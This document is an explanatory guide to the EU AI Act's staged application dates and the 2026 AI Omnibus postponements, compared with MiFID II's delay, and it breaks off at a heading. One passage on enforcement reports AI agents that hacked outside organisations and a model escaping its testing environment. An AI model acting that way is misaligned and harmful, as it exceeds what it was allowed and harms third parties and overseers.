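# How organisations should prepare for AI rules likely to be amended before enforcement

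## How an AI law becomes enforceable, and what can change on the way

A law on artificial intelligence seldom takes effect all at once. Legislators adopt it, it becomes law, and its duties start to apply later, often in stages over years, so that companies can adapt and authorities can hire staff. Legislators can amend the law in the meantime. The European Union did so with its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which became law in August 2024. In July 2026, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", postponed the Act's heaviest duties six days before they would have applied.

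A law enters into force on the day it begins to exist legally. Each duty in it starts to bind on its application date, and one law can have several of these dates. The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its general application date was 2 August 2026. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, contains seven application dates, from 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2028. Throughout 2025, a company could ignore the duties on high-risk systems without breaking the law, even though the Act was in force.

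### What the AI Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can serve many tasks. The examples below come from the *Frequently Asked Questions* and the *AI Act* overview page of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| Category | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use such systems |
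| High-risk systems | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, logging, data quality, human oversight, registration, instructions for users |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfake generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; label and mark generated content |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content; for the most advanced, work to reduce large-scale risks |

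Everything else carries almost no duties. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put that remainder at 85% of AI systems.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways, and each now has its own application date. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit and border control. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system falls under it if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one.

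Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with the tool is a deployer. The bank also becomes a provider if it builds and markets its own tool. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties.

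### The layers between the text and a fine

The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, decide the text of the EU AI Act. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without a national law. Article 113 of the Act sets the dates from which it applies, so changing them requires a new law.

Parliament and the Council have given the Commission powers to adopt measures that rank below the law, including delegated acts, which supplement or amend particular parts of it. The Commission can use delegated acts to revise the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, or the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The AI Omnibus also lets it limit specific AI Act requirements for products where another product law already gives equal protection. Under the European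 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a delegated act enters into force only if neither institution objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more, and either can withdraw the power at any time. The Commission can therefore change which systems count as high-risk without a new law. It cannot move the date on which the high-risk duties start, because its delegated powers do not cover Article 113.

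An implementing act settles uniform details of how a law applies, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on the draft. The important case for AI is the common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission may write itself if the standards it has requested are late or fall short of the request. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission must also see no prospect of a suitable standard within a reasonable period. If one arrives later, the Commission has to repeal the overlapping specification, and a company that built to the specification would then have to check its work against the standard.

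Engineers will work from harmonised standards more than from the Act itself, whose requirements are broad. A phrase such as "human oversight" does not tell a developer what to build or how to test it. The Commission requests the standards, and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI draft them. Most of the AI drafting is done by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it can give a system a "presumption of conformity". Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers, and the burden of proof shifts to them, as the Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. Parliament and the Council control neither the content of the standards nor the pace of drafting,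 and late standards were one of their stated reasons for the postponement.

Guidelines and codes of practice carry less legal force. The Commission writes guidelines to explain how it interprets the law, and has issued them on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Companies and other outside experts help draft codes of practice, and companies choose whether to sign them. More than 180 organisations had signed the code on marking AI-generated content by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

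Signing the code of practice for general-purpose models carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard. The Commission has not yet requested any standard for these models, and it presents the code as a comparable tool. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service updated in October 2026, states that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. Parliament and the Council took the same position in the AI Omnibus, where they described the codes as having "limited legal effect". A model provider can still use a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that it complies, but without the shift in the burden of proof.

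Three kinds of authority then enforce the rules. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities supervise the rest, including most high-risk systems. Member states also designate the "notified bodies", outside organisations that must check certain high-risk systems before sale. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A company in a country without a working authority may have a binding duty but no regulator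 to consult about it.

The last layer is enforcement in particular cases. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from model providers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the questions that the Office expected providers to have already classified their models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. His firm sells that kind of representation, so his reading deserves some caution.

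Some of what a rule requires becomes clear only when an authority, and perhaps a court, decides a case. By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reported doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment at all. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Duties on model providers had by then applied for sixteen months, and it was still unclear how far they reached.

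### Four kinds of change

Change can enter at nearly every one of these layers. Four kinds matter for planning:

- Postponement: a new law sets a later application date. The AI Omnibus moved the duties for Annex III high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- Amendment: a new law, or a delegated act, changes what a duty requires. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and since the AI Omnibus they have to take measures to support it.
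- Late guidance: the document that explains a duty appears just before the duty applies, or after. The Commission published its final text on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before they started to bind, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *AI Act Round-Up*.
- Forbearance: a regulator announces that it will not enforce a binding rule for a time. In December 2017 ESMA, the EU's securities supervisor, gave investment firms six months of leeway on a client-identification rule in MiFID II, the EU's law on investment markets.

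One law can make several of these changes at once, and some may add obligations. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but also added a ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

A postponed duty is not yet legally binding, whereas a duty under forbearance stays in force, and the regulator can start enforcing it with another announcement. The two can feel alike to a company because it faces no inspections in either case.

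The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This gap resembles forbearance, but legislators wrote it into the law in 2024, so every provider could see from the start when it would end. Mätzler, whose firm represented providers during that year, recalls supervision as very cooperative. The questions of 24 August were then based on the premise that the year had been time to prepare.

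### How the EU changes a law it has already passed

The EU amends a law through the same steps it uses to make one, the "ordinary legislative procedure". Only the Commission can formally open the process. For the AI Omnibus, it presented its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council then each worked out a position. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

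Negotiators from the three institutions then met to settle the differences, in talks known as a trilogue. They worked from a table with one column each for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. The version of 8 May 2026 was 228 pages long. Such a table is the best preview an outsider can get of the coming law, but it has no legal force. After the deal, Parliament held its formal vote on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, on 27 July.

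The old text binds until the amending law enters into force, a few days after its publication in the Official Journal. Proposals, political agreements and votes do not change this. On 23 July 2026, for example, both institutions had approved and signed the postponement, but a provider of CV-sorting software was still legally due to meet its full high-risk duties ten days later.

A law can be published long after negotiators agree on it. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on the original AI Act on 9 December 2023, and it was published 216 days later, on 12 July 2024, according to the dates in europeansources.info's summary of the file. The AI Omnibus was published 77 days after the draft agreement of 8 May 2026. At the original Act's pace, it would have appeared in December 2026, four months after the duties it was meant to postpone had started to apply. The institutions hurried because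 the August date was close.

A company subject to the Act has to decide how much to spend on compliance, and on what, before it knows the final rule. A seller of CV-sorting software, for example, now faces duties from 2 December 2027, but that date may move again, and most of the standards setting out how to comply are still drafts. One duty will be to monitor how its product performs after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for this. If the seller waits for the template, it may have only three months to set up the monitoring. If it starts now, it may have to redo part of the work.

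## List which duties moved and which did not: the AI Act since 2024

A company in this position first needs to split the law into separate duties and list each with its own date and status. For the seller of CV-sorting software, each row of the list should give the article that imposes the duty, the role in which the company owes it, the date it takes effect, and whether it already applies, is still to come or has a disputed date. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, advises much the same check for every AI system a company has, and warns that anyone who assumes a blanket extension will overlook duties that still apply.

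The AI Omnibus shows why the check is necessary: it moved some dates, kept most of the others and left at least one unclear.

### How the dates moved

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages. The first bans and the duty on staff AI literacy applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due on 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. Companies publicly called for a pause in mid-2025. The Commission first refused, then on 19 November 2025 proposed pausing the high-risk duties. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules only a year old. The proposal was part of a wider programme to simplify EU law. According to the Council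 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release, the Commission had put forward ten "omnibus" packages by June 2026, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

Talks failed on 28 April 2026, 96 days before the old duties would start. Parliament and the Cypriot presidency of the Council reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The Brussels Times called the deal a surprise in its headline, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, also delivered its opinion on 7 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but the negotiators had already settled the text.

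Approval then went quickly. The member states' ambassadors backed the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament's two lead committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment, health and consumer ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Ministers from other fields can adopt such a law as an "A" item, which means the ambassadors have already agreed the text and no debate is expected.

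The law was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. An EU law that sets no date of its own enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, eleven days after the 2 August deadline it was meant to move. Parliament and the Council therefore cut the wait to three days "as a matter of urgency" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), and the new dates became law on 27 July.

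### The old dates and the new ones

The table lists the duties that matter to most companies and one that falls on governments. Each member state must set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

| Duty | Original date | Date now | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
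| Staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but weaker wording | Applies |
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | To come |
| Telling people about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Marking AI-generated content: systems first sold from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
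| Marking AI-generated content: older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| One sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | To come |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | To come |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | To come |
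| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged | To come |
| Registration of high-risk systems in the EU database | 2 August 2026 | No new date | Disputed |

The two main postponements were sixteen months for the high-risk systems in Annex III and twelve months for those in Annex I. The dates did not change for the first set of bans, the literacy duty, the rules for new general-purpose models, or the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or deepfake.

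One company can have duties in several rows. For example, a bank might score loan applicants with AI, run a customer chatbot under its own name and let its staff use a writing assistant. It has until December 2027 to meet the requirements for credit scoring. Customers should have been able to tell since August 2026 that they are talking to a chatbot, and the duty to support staff AI literacy dates from February 2025. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that banks were glad of the extra time for high-risk systems and that the chatbot rules were still coming in August.

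The AI Omnibus changed which law applies to some products, as well as some dates. It moved machinery, such as an industrial robot with an AI safety function, to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot maker that only changed "2027" to "2028" in its list of duties would still be listing the wrong law. Toys, lifts and medical devices stay under the AI Act, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.

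Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer makes the product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people. The maker of such a product may be able to delete the row entirely.

### Why legislators postponed the high-risk duties

Parliament and the Council give their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. In recital 2 they say compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that check systems before sale were all late. In recital 40 they add that guidance was also late, and conclude that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs and put the rules' effectiveness at risk.

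In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli thinks the member states' delays in appointing national authorities mattered more than the delay in standards, although the public debate was mostly about standards. The Act can apply without standards, since a provider can show compliance in other ways, but it cannot be enforced without national authorities. The record of appointments supports her. In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still named only eight countries whose contact points the Commission had listed, and three of those entries awaited a final national decision.

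These reasons explain only part of the pattern in the table. Missing standards explain why legislators postponed the high-risk duties but not the rules on general-purpose models, which rely on a code of practice. Missing authorities would also be a reason to postpone most of the transparency duties, which national authorities enforce too, but legislators kept those on schedule. The four extra months for marking content have a separate explanation. According to recital 38, providers with systems already on sale needed time to adapt them "without disrupting the market".

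The stated reasons are useful for planning because a company can check them. It is public information whether the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal and whether a given country has appointed its authority. In recital 40, legislators also instructed the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

### Systems already on the market

The later application date also means that more systems count as existing ones. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before they started to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For Annex III systems, the cut-off has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so qualifying systems launched in those sixteen months now get this exemption too.

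The AI Omnibus clarifies that the exemption applies to a type and model, and depends on when the first unit went on sale. If the CV-sorting company launches its product in October 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers in 2028 and 2029 with no additional duties or certification. But if it significantly changes the design after 2 December 2027, it must meet all the high-risk requirements, including the assessment before sale.

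The wording suits physical products better than software, because a maker can leave a scanner's design alone for years, while a software company may retrain its ranking model every few months. Whether a change is "significant" is a matter of judgement, so a company that relies on the exemption should keep a record of the design on the cut-off date and of each change since. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, and the exemption gives no protection against the bans.

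When the delay was still a proposal, critics said it would create a perverse incentive. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that companies would have a reason to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, because those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, expected some firms to rush products out before late 2027 to avoid the cost of complying. These were predictions, with no evidence yet that companies were doing this. The incentive is real for a product whose design will stay the same, but weak if the maker must keep changing the product to stay competitive.

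### "Delayed" does not mean "suspended"

The AI Omnibus delayed some of the AI Act's duties, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against reading the change as a broad pause. The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, and it applies to every provision without a date of its own.

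A company that stopped work in July would have missed two sets of duties. The first, the transparency duties, began on 2 August. Chatbot providers must tell users they are dealing with a machine unless that is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that this duty applies whatever the system's risk class. New systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark their output in machine-readable form. According to Reed Smith, material generated before 2 August needs no mark, and enforcement of the original bans and the literacy duty formally began that day.

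The second set began on 2 December 2026, when older generators had to start marking their output and the new bans took effect. The bans cover more than the apps that prompted them. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also breaks the rule if its general-purpose image generator foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Parliament and the Council give examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. A deployer is liable only if it uses a system for the forbidden purpose. Companies had about four months from the law's entry into force to prepare, and breaches of the bans carry the Act's highest fines.

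Summaries written for companies sometimes get these dates wrong. A law-firm post, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), puts both new high-risk dates in 2026, which is one year too early for Annex III and two for Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the duty to mark AI-generated content correctly in one passage, but in another it reports that the whole duty moved to 2 December 2026. Only systems on the market before 2 August got that extension. A company that relied on the second passage and launched an image generator in September would have been in breach from the first day of sales. Companies should therefore take each date in their lists from the Official Journal and record the article number beside it.

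### When the date itself is unclear

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database before they put them on the market. On 28 July 2026, Henning (2026) reported in the Euractiv article *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027. He also noted that the AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains the duty to register. On a literal reading, companies therefore had to register from 2 August 2026, before the database existed.

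There are two good arguments against that reading. First, the rules that determine whether a system is high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so a provider could argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet. Second, Article 111(2) exempts most systems sold before "the date of application of Chapter III" from the Act unless they later change. Neither argument is conclusive, because Chapter III no longer has a single application date and other parts of it already apply.

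The same gap affects the duties to monitor a high-risk system after sale and to report serious incidents. Both are in Chapter IX, which the AI Omnibus did not postpone. The September 2027 deadline for the Commission's guidance strongly suggests that legislators expected the monitoring duty to start that December, since the deadline would not make sense otherwise.

A company cannot settle a disputed registration date by itself, but it can prepare to register whichever date applies. Annex VIII of the Act lists the information a provider must enter in the database, such as its contact details and the purpose of the system, and much of it will already be in the product file. The seller of CV-sorting software can collect it in an afternoon or two, mark the row "date disputed" in its list of duties, and write down why it has not registered.

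Providers must also register in the database any system that is on the Annex III list but that they conclude poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it with fewer fields to fill in. Companies that deleted the row for this duty when the proposal came out had to restore it.

### Was the delay right?

The Commission, most governments and much of industry thought that rules without standards or authorities would cost companies a lot and protect people unevenly. Before the vote in June, the conservative ECR group announced that it would abstain because the amending law simplified too little, and the liberal Renew group and two far-right groups made the same complaint, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act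 and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the new bans.

Much of the opposition was to particular provisions, not the dates. While the talks were still going on, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* described fears among civil-society groups and some legislators that, without registration, providers could classify their own systems as harmless unnoticed. Parliament and the EU's data protection authorities also resisted the plan to soften the literacy duty. The critics got part of what they wanted. The registration requirement was kept, and companies still have a literacy duty, though they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. However, the exemption for existing systems stayed.

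Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects to the delay for a different reason. She argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main faults lie in its design, so moving the dates gave Brussels more time without fixing them. She says the standards are meant to serve healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that works in one of these may be nearly useless in another. She adds that few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once, and that a provider who could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027. She also doubts that the uncertainty helps the public, since it favours companies with the lawyers and money to cope. The Good Lobby, a civil-society organisation, makes a similar point about compliance costs, which the largest companies absorb most easily.

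Critics and defenders of the delay disagree mainly about what would have happened on 2 August 2026 without it. If Caroli is right that providers could have shown compliance without standards, the public lost sixteen months of protection in countries with a working authority. In other countries, nobody would have enforced the rules, and careful companies would have paid to comply while others risked ignoring them. Because so few authorities were in place, most countries were probably in this second group.

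Raposo's criticism is strongest on standards, because postponing the deadline does not complete the drafts. It is weaker on overlapping laws, where the AI Omnibus changed the Act's design. The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, let manufacturers include AI checks in existing product assessments, and required the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws make an AI Act requirement redundant. Much of that relief still depends on measures the Commission has yet to adopt and, as Raposo notes, on notified bodies that may not be available. If the standards are still drafts in late 2027, legislators will face the same choice they faced in the spring of 2026.

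## Study a postponed rule: MiFID II

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not start before December 2027, so nobody yet knows whether companies gained more by working through the postponement or by pausing. MiFID II, an older EU law on trading in shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments, provides a complete case to study. It was due to apply from 3 January 2017, but legislators postponed it once, by a year, and it started on the new date. Over the following years, they removed or loosened some of its duties.

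### Why firms needed new systems

MiFID II consists of a directive, which member states had to write into national law, and a regulation, MiFIR, which binds firms directly. Parliament and the Council adopted both in May 2014 in response to the financial crisis. Compared with the earlier rules, which took effect in 2007, MiFID II covered more instruments, regulated algorithmic trading and gave investors more protection, according to HM Treasury's impact assessment, *Markets in Financial Instruments Directive II (MiFID II)* (2017).

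Much of this depended on data that regulators did not yet have. Trading venues had to send them a standard description of every instrument, and ESMA, the EU's securities supervisor, was building a database with the national authorities to hold the descriptions. It would collect data from about 300 venues on about 15 million instruments, according to Out-Law's *MiFID II market rules deadline postponed until 2018*. Regulators needed the descriptions to work out which instruments the law covered and which traded often enough that firms had to publish their prices. Investment firms also had to report their trades in a new format and identify each corporate client by a code called a legal entity identifier.

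### How much notice firms had

ESMA also had to draft the technical standards, which are binding rules on details such as the fields in a trade report (unlike the voluntary harmonised standards under the AI Act). Mondaq's *European regulators announce delay for delivery of draft technical standards* (2015) reported that ESMA and the Commission had agreed in May 2015 to move the deadline for the drafts to the end of September. ESMA published them on 28 September. The Commission then had four months to endorse them, and Parliament and the Council had at least one more month to object. The final rules were therefore unlikely to appear before March 2016, which left less than nine months to build and test the systems, according to National Law Review's *ESMA Publishes MiFID II Delay Analysis* (2015). ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, thought some of them needed at least a year.

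On 2 October he warned the Commission in a letter, *Implementation timeline for MIFID/MiFIR*, that several parts of MiFID II would not be working on time. He kept the letter private to avoid "confusion and speculation". Firms heard the warning on 10 November, when he spoke to Parliament's economic committee. The Commission said the same day that it leaned towards delaying the whole package by a year, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA raises the prospect of a delay in MiFID II implementation*.

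| Date | Event | Days left until 3 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2014 | MiFID II appears in the Official Journal | 936 |
| 2 October 2015 | ESMA warns the Commission privately | 459 |
| 10 November 2015 | ESMA warns Parliament in public | 420 |
| 27 November 2015 | Parliament's negotiators accept a one-year delay, with conditions | 403 |
| 10 February 2016 | The Commission proposes the delay | 328 |
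| 30 June 2016 | The delay appears in the Official Journal | 187 |

Firms subject to MiFID II had almost fourteen months of public warning that the date would probably move, and six months of certainty that it would. Companies subject to the AI Act had about eight months of warning from the Commission's proposal and nine days of certainty from the amendment's publication. The MiFID II delay was simpler to pass because it changed little except dates. Parliament and the Council finished it 141 days after the proposal, compared with 247 days for the AI Omnibus.

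National governments had to write the directive into national law by 3 July 2016, and the Commission had not proposed changing that deadline. The European Central Bank recommended moving it by a year as well, according to Mondaq (2016), and legislators agreed. The extension entered into force on 1 July, only two days before the old deadline.

Until then the old date was still the law. In late 2015 CMS advised firms to continue with the undisputed parts of the work and warned that talks about dates would almost inevitably reopen the substance. The talks did so to a small extent. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* (2016), also widened an exemption for non-financial companies that trade to reduce their commercial risks.

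### Why the whole law moved

ESMA had suggested postponing only some articles, by a few months, but the European Commission rejected this. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Commission conceded that most of the investor-protection rules did not depend on the missing data. But it argued that a staged start would force firms to build their systems in stages, at higher cost, and that someone would have to decide which rules could start and which could not.

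Postponing all of MiFID II made investors wait an extra year for protections that firms could have introduced on time. With the AI Omnibus, legislators postponed only some duties. The date for registering high-risk systems is unclear, which is the kind of problem the Commission wanted to avoid with MiFID II in 2016.

### The detailed rules kept coming

The Commission continued to adopt detailed rules during the delay, as it had promised. It adopted an important delegated regulation on 25 April 2016, while the postponement was still a proposal. It also asked ESMA to rethink some of the more contentious drafts, according to Sibos, a banking conference.

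The one-year delay was based on the assumption that the technical standards would be final by June 2016, in which case ESMA expected to have its systems ready by January 2018. The Commission adopted the standards on trade reports and instrument descriptions in July 2016, but they did not appear in the Official Journal until 31 March 2017. That left firms nine months, about as long as the period ESMA had considered too short in 2015. Firms were still better off than under the old date, because they could build to the adopted text from July 2016. Parliament and the Council could only accept or reject that text, so the risk was that they would reject it.

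National laws were late too. In early December 2017, 17 of the 28 member states had not fully transposed the directive, according to National Law Review's *Many EU Countries Have Not Yet Adopted MiFID II* (2017). Three weeks after the rules began to apply, the Commission sent formal warnings to twelve of them, according to Agence Europe's *Twelve member states ordered to transpose MiFID II Directive in full* (2018).

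Supervisors' guidance was also incomplete as MiFID II's start date approached. Stephen Hanks of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, told fund managers to make sensible assumptions, write them down and work from them, according to WatersTechnology's *FCA Urges Buy Side to Make Assumptions on Mifid II Provisions*.

### A fixed date or a moving one

Some critics thought legislators should have tied the start to the completion of the technical rules. On the day of the proposal, a contributor to the financial-technology site Finextra called the new fixed date a missed opportunity, asked what would happen if the rules were not ready by mid-2016, and suggested that MiFID II start twelve months after a specified event. If that event had been the publication of the standards on trade reports, MiFID II would have started on 31 March 2018, about three months later than it did.

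A moving date also has drawbacks. ESMA had mentioned one as an option for the technical rules, and CMS noted that a fixed date makes planning easier, while a moving one keeps the delay as short as possible. In February 2016 a bank could book developers for a January 2018 start. With a moving date, it would have had to guess the start date, and a dispute over one technical standard could have held up the whole law.

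ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives markets, still wants the EU to link start dates to technical standards by law, so that duties begin only after the standards are final and firms have had time to implement them. Its best example is a 2025 duty to clear some interest-rate derivatives through clearing houses in the EU. The duty applied from June 2025, but the standards explaining it appeared in February 2026, so firms faced possibly having to do the work twice. ISDA's members would gain from later start dates, but the Commission acknowledged in 2007 that such mismatches cause avoidable costs. ISDA also rejects the obvious compromise, a moving start date with a final deadline, because firms could still reach the deadline without finished rules. Legislators considered a similar link for the AI Act's high-risk duties and again chose fixed dates.

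### What firms spent and how ready they were

The Commission had estimated one-off costs of €512 million to €732 million across the EU, and €312 million to €586 million a year after that. Later forecasts were much higher:

- IHS Markit's *Counting the cost of MiFID II* (2016) put the bill for 2017 alone at $2.1 billion for the 40 largest investment banks and 400 largest asset managers worldwide.
- Opimas' *MiFID II Spending and Solutions Landscape* forecast more than €2.5 billion to implement the rules and over €700 million a year to keep complying.
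- A writer for the advisory firm Kroll, in *Hedgeweek Mifid II Blog Series*, guessed €6 billion to €10 billion after a conversation with one large institution that still had over 700 staff on the project.

These forecasts and rough guesses suggest that the official estimate was several times too low, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject and do not establish what firms actually spent. IHS Markit also expected the burden to be uneven, with the largest investment banks spending 4.2% of their 2017 technology budgets on MiFID II and the smallest group in its study spending 22.6%.

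Some asset managers kept the original 2017 deadline internally, while others were still at an early planning stage in late 2016. *Who is Ready for MiFID II?* (2017), by the consultancy JWG, surveyed fund managers in May and June 2017. Of the 25 people who answered its question on risk, 92% saw a high or medium risk of not complying by January. The sample is tiny, and JWG was promoting compliance technology. Larger polls from the autumn are hard to reconcile. Markets Media's *Firms More Sanguine on MiFID II* (2017) reported that 57% of about 1,000 people at a London Stock Exchange Group webinar in October expected that they would "probably be okay". Markets Media's *Survey* (2017) reported that only 18% of more than 280 institutions in a November webinar poll had finished preparing. None of these polls measured readiness in January 2018. The best evidence for that month is the measures regulators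 thought necessary.

### Leniency around the start

On 20 December 2017, two weeks before MiFID II began to apply, ESMA (2017) announced that some firms would not obtain identifier codes from all their clients in time. For six months, a firm could trade for a client without a code if it first collected the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. Trading venues could temporarily report their own codes in place of missing ones for issuers outside the EU. The number of clients and issuers with codes then rose sharply, and ESMA let the relief end on 2 July 2018, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018). A firm that had put off collecting codes therefore gained at most six months, on two weeks' notice, and still had to collect the application documents before each affected client could trade.

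The FCA had earlier offered broader leniency. In September 2017 its enforcement director, Mark Steward, promised in *A Better View* not to take action against firms for failing to meet every requirement immediately if they could show they had taken sufficient steps. Firms that had made no genuine attempt could expect different treatment. A written record of preparation was therefore useful even to a firm whose systems were unfinished.

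A few exchanges had firmer relief because it came from the law itself, not from forbearance. A clause in MiFIR let regulators exempt exchanges and clearing houses until July 2020 from giving competitors access to their futures markets. The FCA exempted two exchanges, ICE Futures Europe and the London Metal Exchange, according to its *Statement on transitional arrangements for trading venues under MiFIR Article 54(2)*.

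### The power to hold back enforcement

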